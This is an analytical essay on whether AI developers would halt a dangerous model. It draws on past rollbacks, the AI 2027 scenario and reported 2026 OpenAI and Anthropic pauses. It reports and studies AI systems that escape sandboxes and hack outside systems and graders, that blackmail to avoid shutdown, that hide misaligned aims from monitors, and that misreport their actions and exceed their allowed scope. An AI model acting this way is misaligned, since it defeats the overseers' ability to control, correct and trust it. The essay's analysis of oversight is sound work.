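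These findings are only suggestive. The households reported their own behavior, and the statistical terms for how the effect of concern changes with distance were not individually significant. Taking bottles to a bottle bank in Munich is also very different from making a decision on the board of a frontier developer. A company has shareholders and competitors who punish it for giving up revenue, so it might be even more easily deterred than a household by the burden of acting on a concern, but it also has lawyers and safety staff whose job is to think about harm.

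A cheap rollback is weak evidence that a developer is cautious. If the low-cost hypothesis holds for developers, knowing that a developer is cautious may also reveal little about what it will do under pressure. In the table above, a cautious developer makes a costly halt with probability 0.5. If the true value were 0.15, even a developer known for certain to be cautious would be expected to carry on 85% of the time.

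### What a cheap reversal does show

The best defense of the argument from reversals is that halting takes ability as well as motive. A company must detect the fault, reach a decision and carry it out. Microsoft did all of this within a day, and OpenAI within about five days. They needed monitoring, people with the authority to act and, in OpenAI's case, a fallback version ready to use. Some of these abilities would be useful in a much more serious emergency, and a company that lacked them would be more dangerous however much its leaders cared.

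The experiment by Wyss and colleagues is a loose analogy. Among participants with strong environmental attitudes, those with high self-control gave up the bonus in about 41% of choices and those with low self-control in about 30%. Among people with especially low self-control, attitudes did not predict behavior. Good intentions made a difference only for people able to act on them, and the same is probably true of organizations.

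Suppose we add to the Bayesian example a 20% chance that a developer is unable to halt quickly. Such a developer manages a cheap rollback only 30% of the time and never manages a costly halt. The rest behave as in the table, so they make a cheap rollback 91.5% of the time on average. After one cheap rollback, the chance that the developer is unable to halt quickly falls from 20% to about 8%. The chance of a costly halt later rises from about 18% to 21%, and almost all of this increase comes from learning about the developer's ability rather than its motives. These numbers are invented too, but they show why it would be wrong to dismiss cheap reversals completely.

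A failure to make a cheap reversal would be more informative than a success, because people already expect a company to withdraw an embarrassing chatbot. When C is smaller than R, even a selfish company should halt, so if it carries on, something else has gone wrong. It may not have noticed the fault, its managers may have been unable to agree, or it may have tried to stop the system and failed. Any of these could also prevent a costly halt. In the example, one failure raises the chance that the developer is unable to halt from 20% to about 67% and lowers the chance of a costly halt from about 18% to 6%, whereas a success raised the chance of a costly halt by only three percentage points.

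Withdrawing a product is often impossible or excessive, so not every product that stayed online should count as a failure. OpenAI's decision to launch the flattering update is closer to one because C was so small, though even a cautious company might have missed the importance of such a vague warning.

Tay's accidental return a week after the shutdown is a clearer example. Microsoft had good reason to keep Tay offline and nothing to lose by doing so, which means the mistake can't have been due to any loss from halting. The return is better evidence about Microsoft's ability to keep a system halted than the shutdown is about its willingness to halt one.

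## Besides its cost, how would a halt during a fast takeover differ?

A developer in a fast takeover might have none of the advantages that developers had in earlier halts. Microsoft would have found it easy to decide to halt Tay even if the chatbot had been valuable, because users had posted the evidence themselves, nobody disputed it, and the shutdown hurt no one. Google and OpenAI had most of the same advantages when they paused Gemini's images of people and rolled back the flattering GPT-4o. They could take days to decide, their users had an older version or could do without, and neither product resisted.

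The public might not see the problem, since a model like Agent-4 works only inside the company. The developer would have to find it through its own monitoring, which already produces a huge number of alerts. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. In more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analyzed, the monitor blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of them to people. Most of these alerts presumably involve harmless behavior, and a real warning could easily look like one of them.

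Tests before release can miss rare behavior. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how OpenAI replays about 1.3 million past conversations to predict how a new model will behave. The method can't detect anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a behavior could occur 5,000 times in an agent workforce that makes a billion decisions.

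### What a warning sign could mean

Suppose that staff do notice an alarm. They can interpret it in at least three ways, and each calls for a different response.

| Reading | Sensible response | If the reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing artifact: the test itself produced the odd result | Repair the test and carry on | A dangerous model keeps running, and staff trust the alarm less next time |
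| Fixable bug: training rewarded the wrong behavior | Retrain the model, test it again and carry on | Retraining may remove the symptom and leave the cause |
| Real misalignment: the model has aims of its own and hides them | Stop using the model and recheck its past work | The developer has given up weeks of work for nothing |

OpenBrain's evidence in *AI 2027* fits all three. Agent-4 does safety research, so it has to think about deception and takeover, and a probe that detects these topics may be detecting only that research. But Agent-4 also seems to think about them during unrelated work. Its better performance when researchers add noise could be a sign of sabotage or another unexplained neural network quirk.

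Better tests would help, but the science behind them is immature. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that a model can depart from its users' intentions for a mundane reason, such as failing to realize that someone going to a car wash needs to bring the car. It can also lie to advance some deeper goal. According to CSIS, experiments cannot yet fully explain why such behavior emerges.

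Some behavior of today's models falls between a bug and real misalignment. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a fairly general tendency to appear to have done a task well, possibly at the expense of other things. The post attributes this to a jumble of motivations that worked in training, rather than to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. If that is right, there is no deliberate scheme to stop, but the tendency is too general for a developer to expect one small fix to remove it.

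Reasonable people can disagree widely about the same alarms. Suppose a manager initially thinks a model is 70% likely to be sound, 25% likely to have a bug and 5% likely to be misaligned. Suppose also that an alarm goes off 10% of the time with a sound model, 30% with a buggy one and 60% with a misaligned one. By Bayes' rule, the manager's probability of misalignment rises to 17% after one alarm, 38% after two and 59% after three.

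A colleague who started at 1% for misalignment and 29% for a bug would reach only 20% after the same three alarms. The manager and the colleague could then vote differently on a halt even if both were careful and honest. The calculation assumes that the alarms are independent. If all three came from one faulty probe, they would provide little more evidence than a single alarm, and the manager should stay near 17%.

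A divided leadership will probably prefer to treat the fault as a bug, because the company can then respond to it without stopping. That was the right diagnosis for the flattering GPT-4o, but retraining can also destroy evidence of misalignment. In the ending of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain keeps racing, the company changes the model's written rules and retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. From outside, a fixed model would look much the same as one that had learned to hide its aims.

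Asking independent experts might not settle the matter. In November 2026, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman at Redwood Research argued that Google DeepMind's safety reports on two new Gemini 4 models did not demonstrate a low risk of losing control. Google DeepMind had concluded in those reports that the models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. Laboratory experiments can be disputed in the same way. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* points out that some people attribute the lack of real harm in such experiments to the models still being too weak. They may be right, but that also means nobody yet has evidence that stronger models will cause harm.

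### Caught trying to escape

Catching a model in the act might not end the ambiguity. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, raised this possibility in a 2024 post, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He had often talked to people who thought that evidence of serious misalignment would persuade developers to stop. To test this, he imagined a company whose AI systems can do almost all intellectual work and are mostly doing AI research for the company itself. He argued that even if staff caught the AI trying to escape, the company might not be convinced to withdraw it.

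His reasoning is mostly about how colleagues would respond. They could say that one incident proves little because AI models often do strange things, and that the model may have been imitating something in its training data or misunderstood its task. They could add that the model is doing an enormous amount of valuable work and that competitors are close behind. The people who want to stop have to show that the model has a hidden aim, while their opponents only have to offer a plausible alternative explanation.

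This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often a developer would react this way. It is most convincing for a single incident. If the model tried repeatedly, in different settings and with a consistent plan, the innocent explanations would be harder to believe, though the company might need to keep using the model for weeks to see that pattern.

Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI has since paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause shows that a developer can react to its models breaking out, but it is only a partial test. According to Amodei, these agents had also tried to hack the program that was grading them, so the attack is easier to see as a fault in training than as a plan to escape human control. A pause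 to repair the training would then be enough, whereas Shlegeris was asking whether a company would stop using the model.

### Six votes to four

*AI 2027* imagines such an argument among the people who have to decide. The scene is fiction, and its writers chose the result. Worried researchers ask an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to end all internal use of Agent-4. They say that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that there is a serious chance of a takeover. Less worried colleagues again point to the inconclusive evidence and the Chinese competitor. They say that the only ways to slow down safely are to sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a last-minute treaty, and that both seem extreme and unlikely.

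The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Two members changing their minds would reverse the result, which in the story decides whether humanity survives. The members who vote to slow down are responding to public pressure as well as their own fears, and without the whistleblower's leak, the vote might have gone the other way.

Even the committee that votes to slow down doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately. It cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate and brings in outside researchers. When they question isolated copies, the answers contradict each other, and the leadership finally has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. A footnote says this evidence would have been "far more than enough evidence for most people".

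This is fairly sensible for a divided committee. A partial halt can win over members who would reject a complete one, and it can produce the missing evidence. But it takes time, and it leaves a possibly dangerous system running during the investigation. A company might also settle for a much weaker compromise, such as the extra training and monitoring that OpenBrain's chief executive proposes.

### Four days

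OpenAI started fully rolling back the flattering GPT-4o update four days after its release began. The company had time to watch how people used the update for two of those days, because the model was not becoming more dangerous in the meantime.

OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so in four days it would make about seven months' worth. Each copy of Agent-4 thinks at about 50 times human speed, so in those four days it would have the equivalent of 200 days to think. Even during a four-hour board meeting, each copy could do as much thinking as a person does in five 40-hour weeks.

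Real development is much slower than this. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that progress in Anthropic's models had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025. At that pace, four days yield roughly as much progress as a week did before. A developer that took four days to respond today would not lose much by the delay.

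How much a delay matters depends on how long the developer has before a halt stops working. Suppose one company decides in four days, as OpenAI did, while another needs 12 days of tests to find out what the alarm means and then a week of meetings. The table shows how much time each would have left after deciding, if the time available is measured from the first alarm. All the periods except OpenAI's four days are invented.

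| Time until a halt no longer works | Left after 4 days | Left after 19 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 days | None (12 days too late) |
| 3 weeks | 17 days | 2 days |
| 12 weeks | 80 days | 65 days |

If a company had three weeks and acted as fast as OpenAI, which took four days, it would still have more than two weeks left, so a takeoff measured in weeks doesn't by itself make a halt impossible. The time needed to interpret the evidence and agree on a decision could be a bigger problem. The four days also understate how long OpenAI took to respond, because they are counted from the launch, and its testers had noticed something wrong before then.

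A developer could save time by deciding in advance which alarms would trigger a halt. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain and the government agree in August 2027 to have an emergency system for shutting down any data center where something suspicious happens. When the evidence against Agent-4 appears in September, they still argue about whether it is serious enough to justify stopping.

### When the company runs on the model

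Nobody at Microsoft needed Tay to do their job, but frontier developers increasingly rely on their own models for research, programming and security. Halting one of these models internally would disrupt the organization that has to carry out the halt.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave the problem to Claude, which found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would normally have needed two or three days.

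Raj reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic had not found any area in which it worked fully autonomously.

METR's estimate gives a rough idea of what Anthropic would lose by giving up this help. Diario Popular reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use in research and development. If Anthropic lost 80% of the extra 0.9, its pace would fall from 1.9 times the earlier rate to about 1.2 times. The real effect is very uncertain, because METR thought the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version.

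The immediate disruption could be worse than this calculation suggests, because people have reorganized their work around the model. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months. If Claude suddenly became unavailable, such employees would have to write code by hand again and maintain a large amount of code that Claude had written.

Developers normally still have the previous version of a model, which could take over much of the work, though more slowly, as Agent-3 would at OpenBrain. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, a more transparent replacement speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead but can continue working.

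The older model a company returns to may have the same fault. OpenAI went back to a version of GPT-4o that was also sycophantic, and *AI 2027* describes all of Agent-4's predecessors as misaligned too. If the suspect model has written or reviewed much of the company's software, the company also has to question whether the systems it uses to run and monitor the older model are safe.

A halt is most awkward when the developer depends on the AI for security. Agent-4 watches OpenBrain's network for intruders and tests it for weaknesses, and the company fears Chinese hackers. Switching off Agent-4 could expose OpenBrain to them, while keeping it would leave a possibly hostile system in charge of the defenses. A halt could also put customers at risk. Anthropic says that its model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, so defenders of computer systems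 would lose a valuable tool if a developer withdrew such a model. Executives who wanted to continue could say, sincerely and with some justification, that a halt would hurt people.

### A system that can argue back

No product in the famous cases tried to influence the decision to withdraw it, but newer models have shown that they can try. *The perilous state of frontier AI* describes a controlled study from 2025 in which leading models, acting as assistants with access to a company's email, blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid a shutdown. The situation was artificial, so the study doesn't show that a model would do this in ordinary use.

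A more capable system would probably avoid obvious moves such as blackmailing its developer or copying itself to another data center, since these would risk proving its accusers right. *AI 2027* argues that Agent-4 would have more to lose than to gain by escaping, because someone would eventually notice. In the scenario, Agent-4 becomes more careful after the vote to continue.

The model could also influence the decision to halt through its ordinary work. A company that relies on it for safety research may ask it to explain the alarms, and it could give a reassuring answer that few people could check. Even if the company's leadership made the decision without consulting the model, much of their information might come from its work. Good behavior during the investigation would be little evidence that the model was harmless, since a patiently scheming model would behave well too.

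### Why graver evidence might help

All of this makes a halt harder, but evidence of a more serious danger might also persuade people to stop who would ignore a flattering chatbot. Amodei thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to learn much from about the risks. By September 2026 he was calling for a slower pace, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident, even though it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

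Others also acted that month. Ghaffary reports that an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI's Sam Altman and several other company leaders urged slower development, though they disagreed about how. The flattering GPT-4o caused a scandal and later lawsuits over deaths, but prompted no comparable response. AI company leaders seem more alarmed by the prospect of losing control of their systems than by harm to some of their users.

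Employees could also expose a secret project to public pressure, as the whistleblower does in *AI 2027*. Governments could make stopping easier too. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the US president shuts down the projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, which helps it regain its lead.

But alarm doesn't necessarily lead to action. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. In a study that ended in late October, METR found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Most of that year came before Amodei's call to slow down, so this doesn't show that he broke his word. Still, the study gives little reason to expect the pace to fall by itself. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder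 Sam McCandlish says that METR thinks development could, by default, accelerate further.

An AI accident that killed a few people might do more than internal warnings to persuade a developer to stop before something much worse happened. It would make the danger public and hard to deny, and it would give governments a reason to step in. Uber continued its self-driving tests after a manager's warning but stopped them after a pedestrian's death.

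A small disaster could prompt developers to halt only if it came early enough. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That might leave little time between a small disaster and a very large one. A system waiting for its chance to take over would also try to avoid causing a small disaster. The early accidents would then come mostly from clumsier models, and developers could treat each one as a bug to fix.

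## What did OpenAI halt in 2026, and what did it give up?

OpenAI halted work on its newest models several times in 2026 and gave up much more than it had by rolling back the flattering GPT-4o. It stopped training runs, took a research model away from its own staff and canceled a launch planned for the following month. The table lists these halts in order. "Inference" means running a model after its training.

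| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length | What carried on | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a research model built for very long tasks | The model evaded its restrictions | Not disclosed | Presumably, work with other models | 20 July, after access had resumed |
| Inference in research clusters with code or internet tools | Hugging Face break-in | Varied; some work was still on hold in late August | Work that OpenAI had checked and cleared | 18 August |
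| RL on the newest models intended for release | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | Other research | 18 August |
| The largest planned RL run | The break-in and concerns about Astra | Until 28 August; start not disclosed | Smaller training runs | 18 August, during the hold |
| Work on Astra below a new security standard | Test results | Varied | Work that met the standard | 7 August |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Products on sale | 25 September, during the pause |
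| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | No new date | Work on the underlying model | 28 September |

### A pause inside the company

The first halt involved a model that could work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong during limited use inside the company. Once, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it escaped its restricted environment and posted them on a public website.

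OpenAI cut off access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. It then reran some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged the rest minor. It restored limited access several weeks before it disclosed any of this publicly.

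This was a small halt, since the model was not on sale and only some employees were using it. But no angry users or journalists were pressing OpenAI. C and R in the earlier decision rule were both low, so concern about harm probably contributed to the decision. That makes the pause better evidence than Tay's shutdown, although the evidence comes from an account that OpenAI chose to publish after the repair had worked.

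### The Hugging Face break-in

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators traced a much more serious incident to the company's own models. Earlier in July, agents taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early warning signs. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it and the cybersecurity tests resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not realize that agents had been communicating with one another. The break-in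 followed within about a week.

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the halt. As before Uber's crash and the launch of HH, work continued despite an insider's warning. But at OpenAI in 2026, the people who could have stopped the tests apparently never received the warning with its meaning intact. The delay is therefore better evidence about the company's ability to halt than about its willingness.

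After OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that might reach the internet, and locked away the weights of the model chiefly responsible. It also paused RL for two weeks, as it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

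A separate worry prolonged the slowdown. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the break-in, so OpenAI based this pause on test results alone, though it was probably easier to order while so much other work was already on hold.

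Much of OpenAI's research continued. The company moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first so that this work could resume early. Fortune reported that the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold. In September OpenAI said the pause put its commitment to slow or stop "into action", but added that it "did not halt all research".

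OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published four days later, reported that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. By then, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for a release. The company would initially limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

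The company's own tests supported this decision. In a simulation based on the evaluation that led to the break-in, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

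These results suggest that OpenAI used the time to improve its models and didn't just wait for media attention to fade. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, the released model, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks through the software supply chain. The two sets of tests measured different behavior, so both results could be right, but OpenAI's tests alone would have given a more favorable view of the model.

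### Eleven days in September

GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September. Less than three weeks later, a different model that OpenAI was training got online and used an outside chatbot, even though its training environment was supposed to have no internet access.

According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, which confused the people responding, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

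Under rules OpenAI had published in August, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this alert was one of those, they missed the deadline by about two hours. The delay did no known harm, but two and a half hours would have been equivalent to 125 hours for Agent-4.

OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, its broadest halt of the year.

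News reports give two dates for the incident. Singh's short Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates it to 2 September, as does a nearly identical report on NDTV. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, dates it to 20 September, as do Exame and Mint.

OpenAI's statement of 23 October supports the later date, 20 September. In it, as quoted by the Tribune, OpenAI said that training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. A pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days. The short report may have dropped the zero from "20".

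Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had some outside connection. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted training with stored copies of web pages in place of live internet access.

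The pause was therefore long enough to find and fix many faults. Because there were so many, the search may have missed some, and OpenAI admits that future models may find others.

The public learned of this pause about five days after it began, but OpenAI did not disclose the restart for 22 days. For most of October, outsiders could reasonably have believed that the most capable models were still on hold. Anyone who hoped to use the pause as evidence of restraint, or to press for a longer one, did not know that it had already ended.

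### The canceled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also canceled a major release while the September pause was still in force. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, for complex tasks with little human supervision.

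Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always accurately report which actions it had taken. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization, which means staying within what the user has allowed. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. The two faults are more dangerous together, since a user who gets a false account of an agent's work may never learn that it went too far.

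According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. It is unclear how much worse it did or how close it came to passing.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is hard to balance letting an agent push through obstacles with keeping it within its permitted scope. An agent that gives up easily is safe but not very useful, while one that never gives up may treat a restriction as another obstacle. OpenAI had seen something similar in its long-horizon model a few months earlier.

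OpenAI launched HH in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts. This time it canceled the launch after poor results in formal evaluations, in line with its pledge after the earlier failure. The two decisions suggest that OpenAI has become more cautious, or at least that it now measures more of the behavior it should worry about.

OpenAI kept the model and planned to find out what had caused the faults. It also planned to keep refining the underlying model, which could become part of later versions of GPT-6. It released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time. Coverage of the decision concerns the public release, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI's own staff could use GPT-6.1 Astra once internal inference resumed on 1 October. If they could, the cancellation protected customers but did little about the danger of a misaligned model working inside the company.

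Independent experts mostly approved of the halt. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies will stop a release when safety tests fall short. He also wanted independent oversight, so that such choices don't depend only on a company's voluntary process, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may leave the cause in place. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed, calling the decision "one small step". He argued for enforceable government rules because he sees less change the more AI companies talk about slowing down.

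Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm. His comparison also suggests a commercial reason for canceling as well as a safety one, since few businesses want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work.

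### What the halts cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no amounts. A rough estimate of what OpenAI gave up has to consider research time, computing power and sales separately.

OpenAI's models intended for release went without RL for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, or 25 days in all. The largest run may have lost more time. If it would otherwise have been running from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in, it lost 39 days to the hold that ended on 28 August and another 11 in September, a total of 50. That total is probably too high, because the run may not have been ready to start in July.

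A company that stops some of its training for 25 days can lose less than 25 days of progress. OpenAI's researchers kept running experiments, and the company moved some staff to security and alignment work that it would have needed eventually. If, for illustration, half of its useful progress stopped, it lost 12 or 13 days. It lost even less of its lead if its rivals also slowed down, and Anthropic paused some of its own work in the same period. OpenBrain, with its two-month lead, would have stayed barely ahead even after losing the 50 days.

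The computing power OpenAI left unused is harder to estimate. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips that run AI models. If 100,000 of them had stood idle for 39 days, OpenAI would have lost about 94 million hours of chip time, worth roughly $280 million at a hypothetical price of $3 an hour. For the 11 days in September, the figure would be about $79 million.

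The true loss was probably smaller, since OpenAI could use the chips for other experiments while the large run was on hold. It also used a vast amount of computing power to have agents search for security flaws, according to Business Standard.

Monitoring is a more lasting burden. OpenAI estimated in August that its new system added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the inference it monitored. Work that took 100 units of computing power now takes 120, so a fixed number of chips can do about a sixth less of it. OpenAI gives up this capacity to continue more safely rather than to halt, and the loss lasts as long as it keeps the safeguards.

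OpenAI apparently gave up least in sales. The pauses affected research, and customers could keep using their existing products. Astra's delay postponed whatever the new model would have earned in August. But when OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra. That model had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called it a "generational leap".

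OpenAI's annual revenue was tens of billions of dollars by then. If it was $50 billion, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised it by 2% for the three months until a better version was ready, canceling the release cost $250 million, or 0.5% of a year's revenue. The 2% is a guess. The loss could be close to zero if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol satisfied nearly everyone, or several times higher if large customers moved to a competitor with a more persistent agent.

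On these estimates, OpenAI gave up some weeks of research and perhaps several hundred million dollars. That is far more than Microsoft lost by withdrawing Tay or Google lost by pausing its generated images of people, but OpenAI could easily survive the loss. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, seemed to have the lost time in mind when she spoke to reporters in August. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes her as saying that the company would meet higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development".

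### Why OpenAI stopped

The halts of 2026 are better evidence that developers will stop than any of the three famous reversals, because OpenAI slowed its central work while competing for the lead. The canceled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is especially strong evidence because the model had not harmed anyone in public, outsiders had no screenshots of its faults, and OpenAI had a launch date in mind. The company also acted on internal evidence when it withdrew the long-horizon model from its staff and when it restricted work on Astra on 7 August. Before 2026, the clearest example of a developer acting on internal evidence was the rollback of o4-mini, which was little known and required little sacrifice.

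But OpenAI had selfish reasons to be careful when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because its agents had already broken into another company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its image.

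In the decision rule, R was unusually high even before the launch. Suppose releasing GPT-6.1 Astra carried a 10% risk of another public incident, and an incident would cost OpenAI $3 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and political trouble. The expected loss would be $300 million, more than the $250 million loss from canceling, so even a company indifferent to everyone else would have canceled. If the risk was 5%, the expected loss would be only $150 million, and canceling would be a sign of concern about harm. Outsiders don't know which risk figure is closer to the truth.

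OpenAI's public position also made it awkward to launch the model. Altman had backed Anthropic's call for slower development earlier that month, so launching a model a few weeks later despite its failed safety tests would have looked hypocritical. This may be an example of tying hands, where a public commitment makes it harder to change course later. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference.

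Concern for reputation explains the September pause less well. The model's contact with an outside chatbot did no known damage, and OpenAI seems to have begun the pause the same day, well before the public heard about the incident. It could have stopped only that run, but it paused work on all of its most capable models. In doing so, it reacted to what the incident revealed about its defenses, which it had just spent weeks strengthening, and not merely to the harm done. It may also have feared the story coming out while training continued, but that can't fully explain such a broad halt.

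OpenAI decided for itself when each pause should end. It published a good deal about its reasons, but outsiders could not check whether it had resumed too early. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that training will stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not explain what those improvements would be.

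OpenAI has since made its procedures more formal. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which it published on 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI also now uses safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These bodies could make a halt more likely when managers disagree, but both belong to OpenAI.

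In its November statement, OpenAI described the training pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as steps it takes when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". This is a fair description of 2026, because each time OpenAI could hope to repair the fault and carry on, usually within weeks. It has not yet had to decide whether to keep a model on hold when nobody knows how to make it safe and a rival is about to catch up.

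## What did Anthropic hold back in 2026, and what did it give up?

Anthropic had a working version of its first product, the chatbot Claude, in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. It did not release Claude until March 2023. Amodei has cited this delay of about six months as an example of Anthropic putting safety before revenue. He has also said he worried about starting a race between AI companies, but the race started anyway. ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot.

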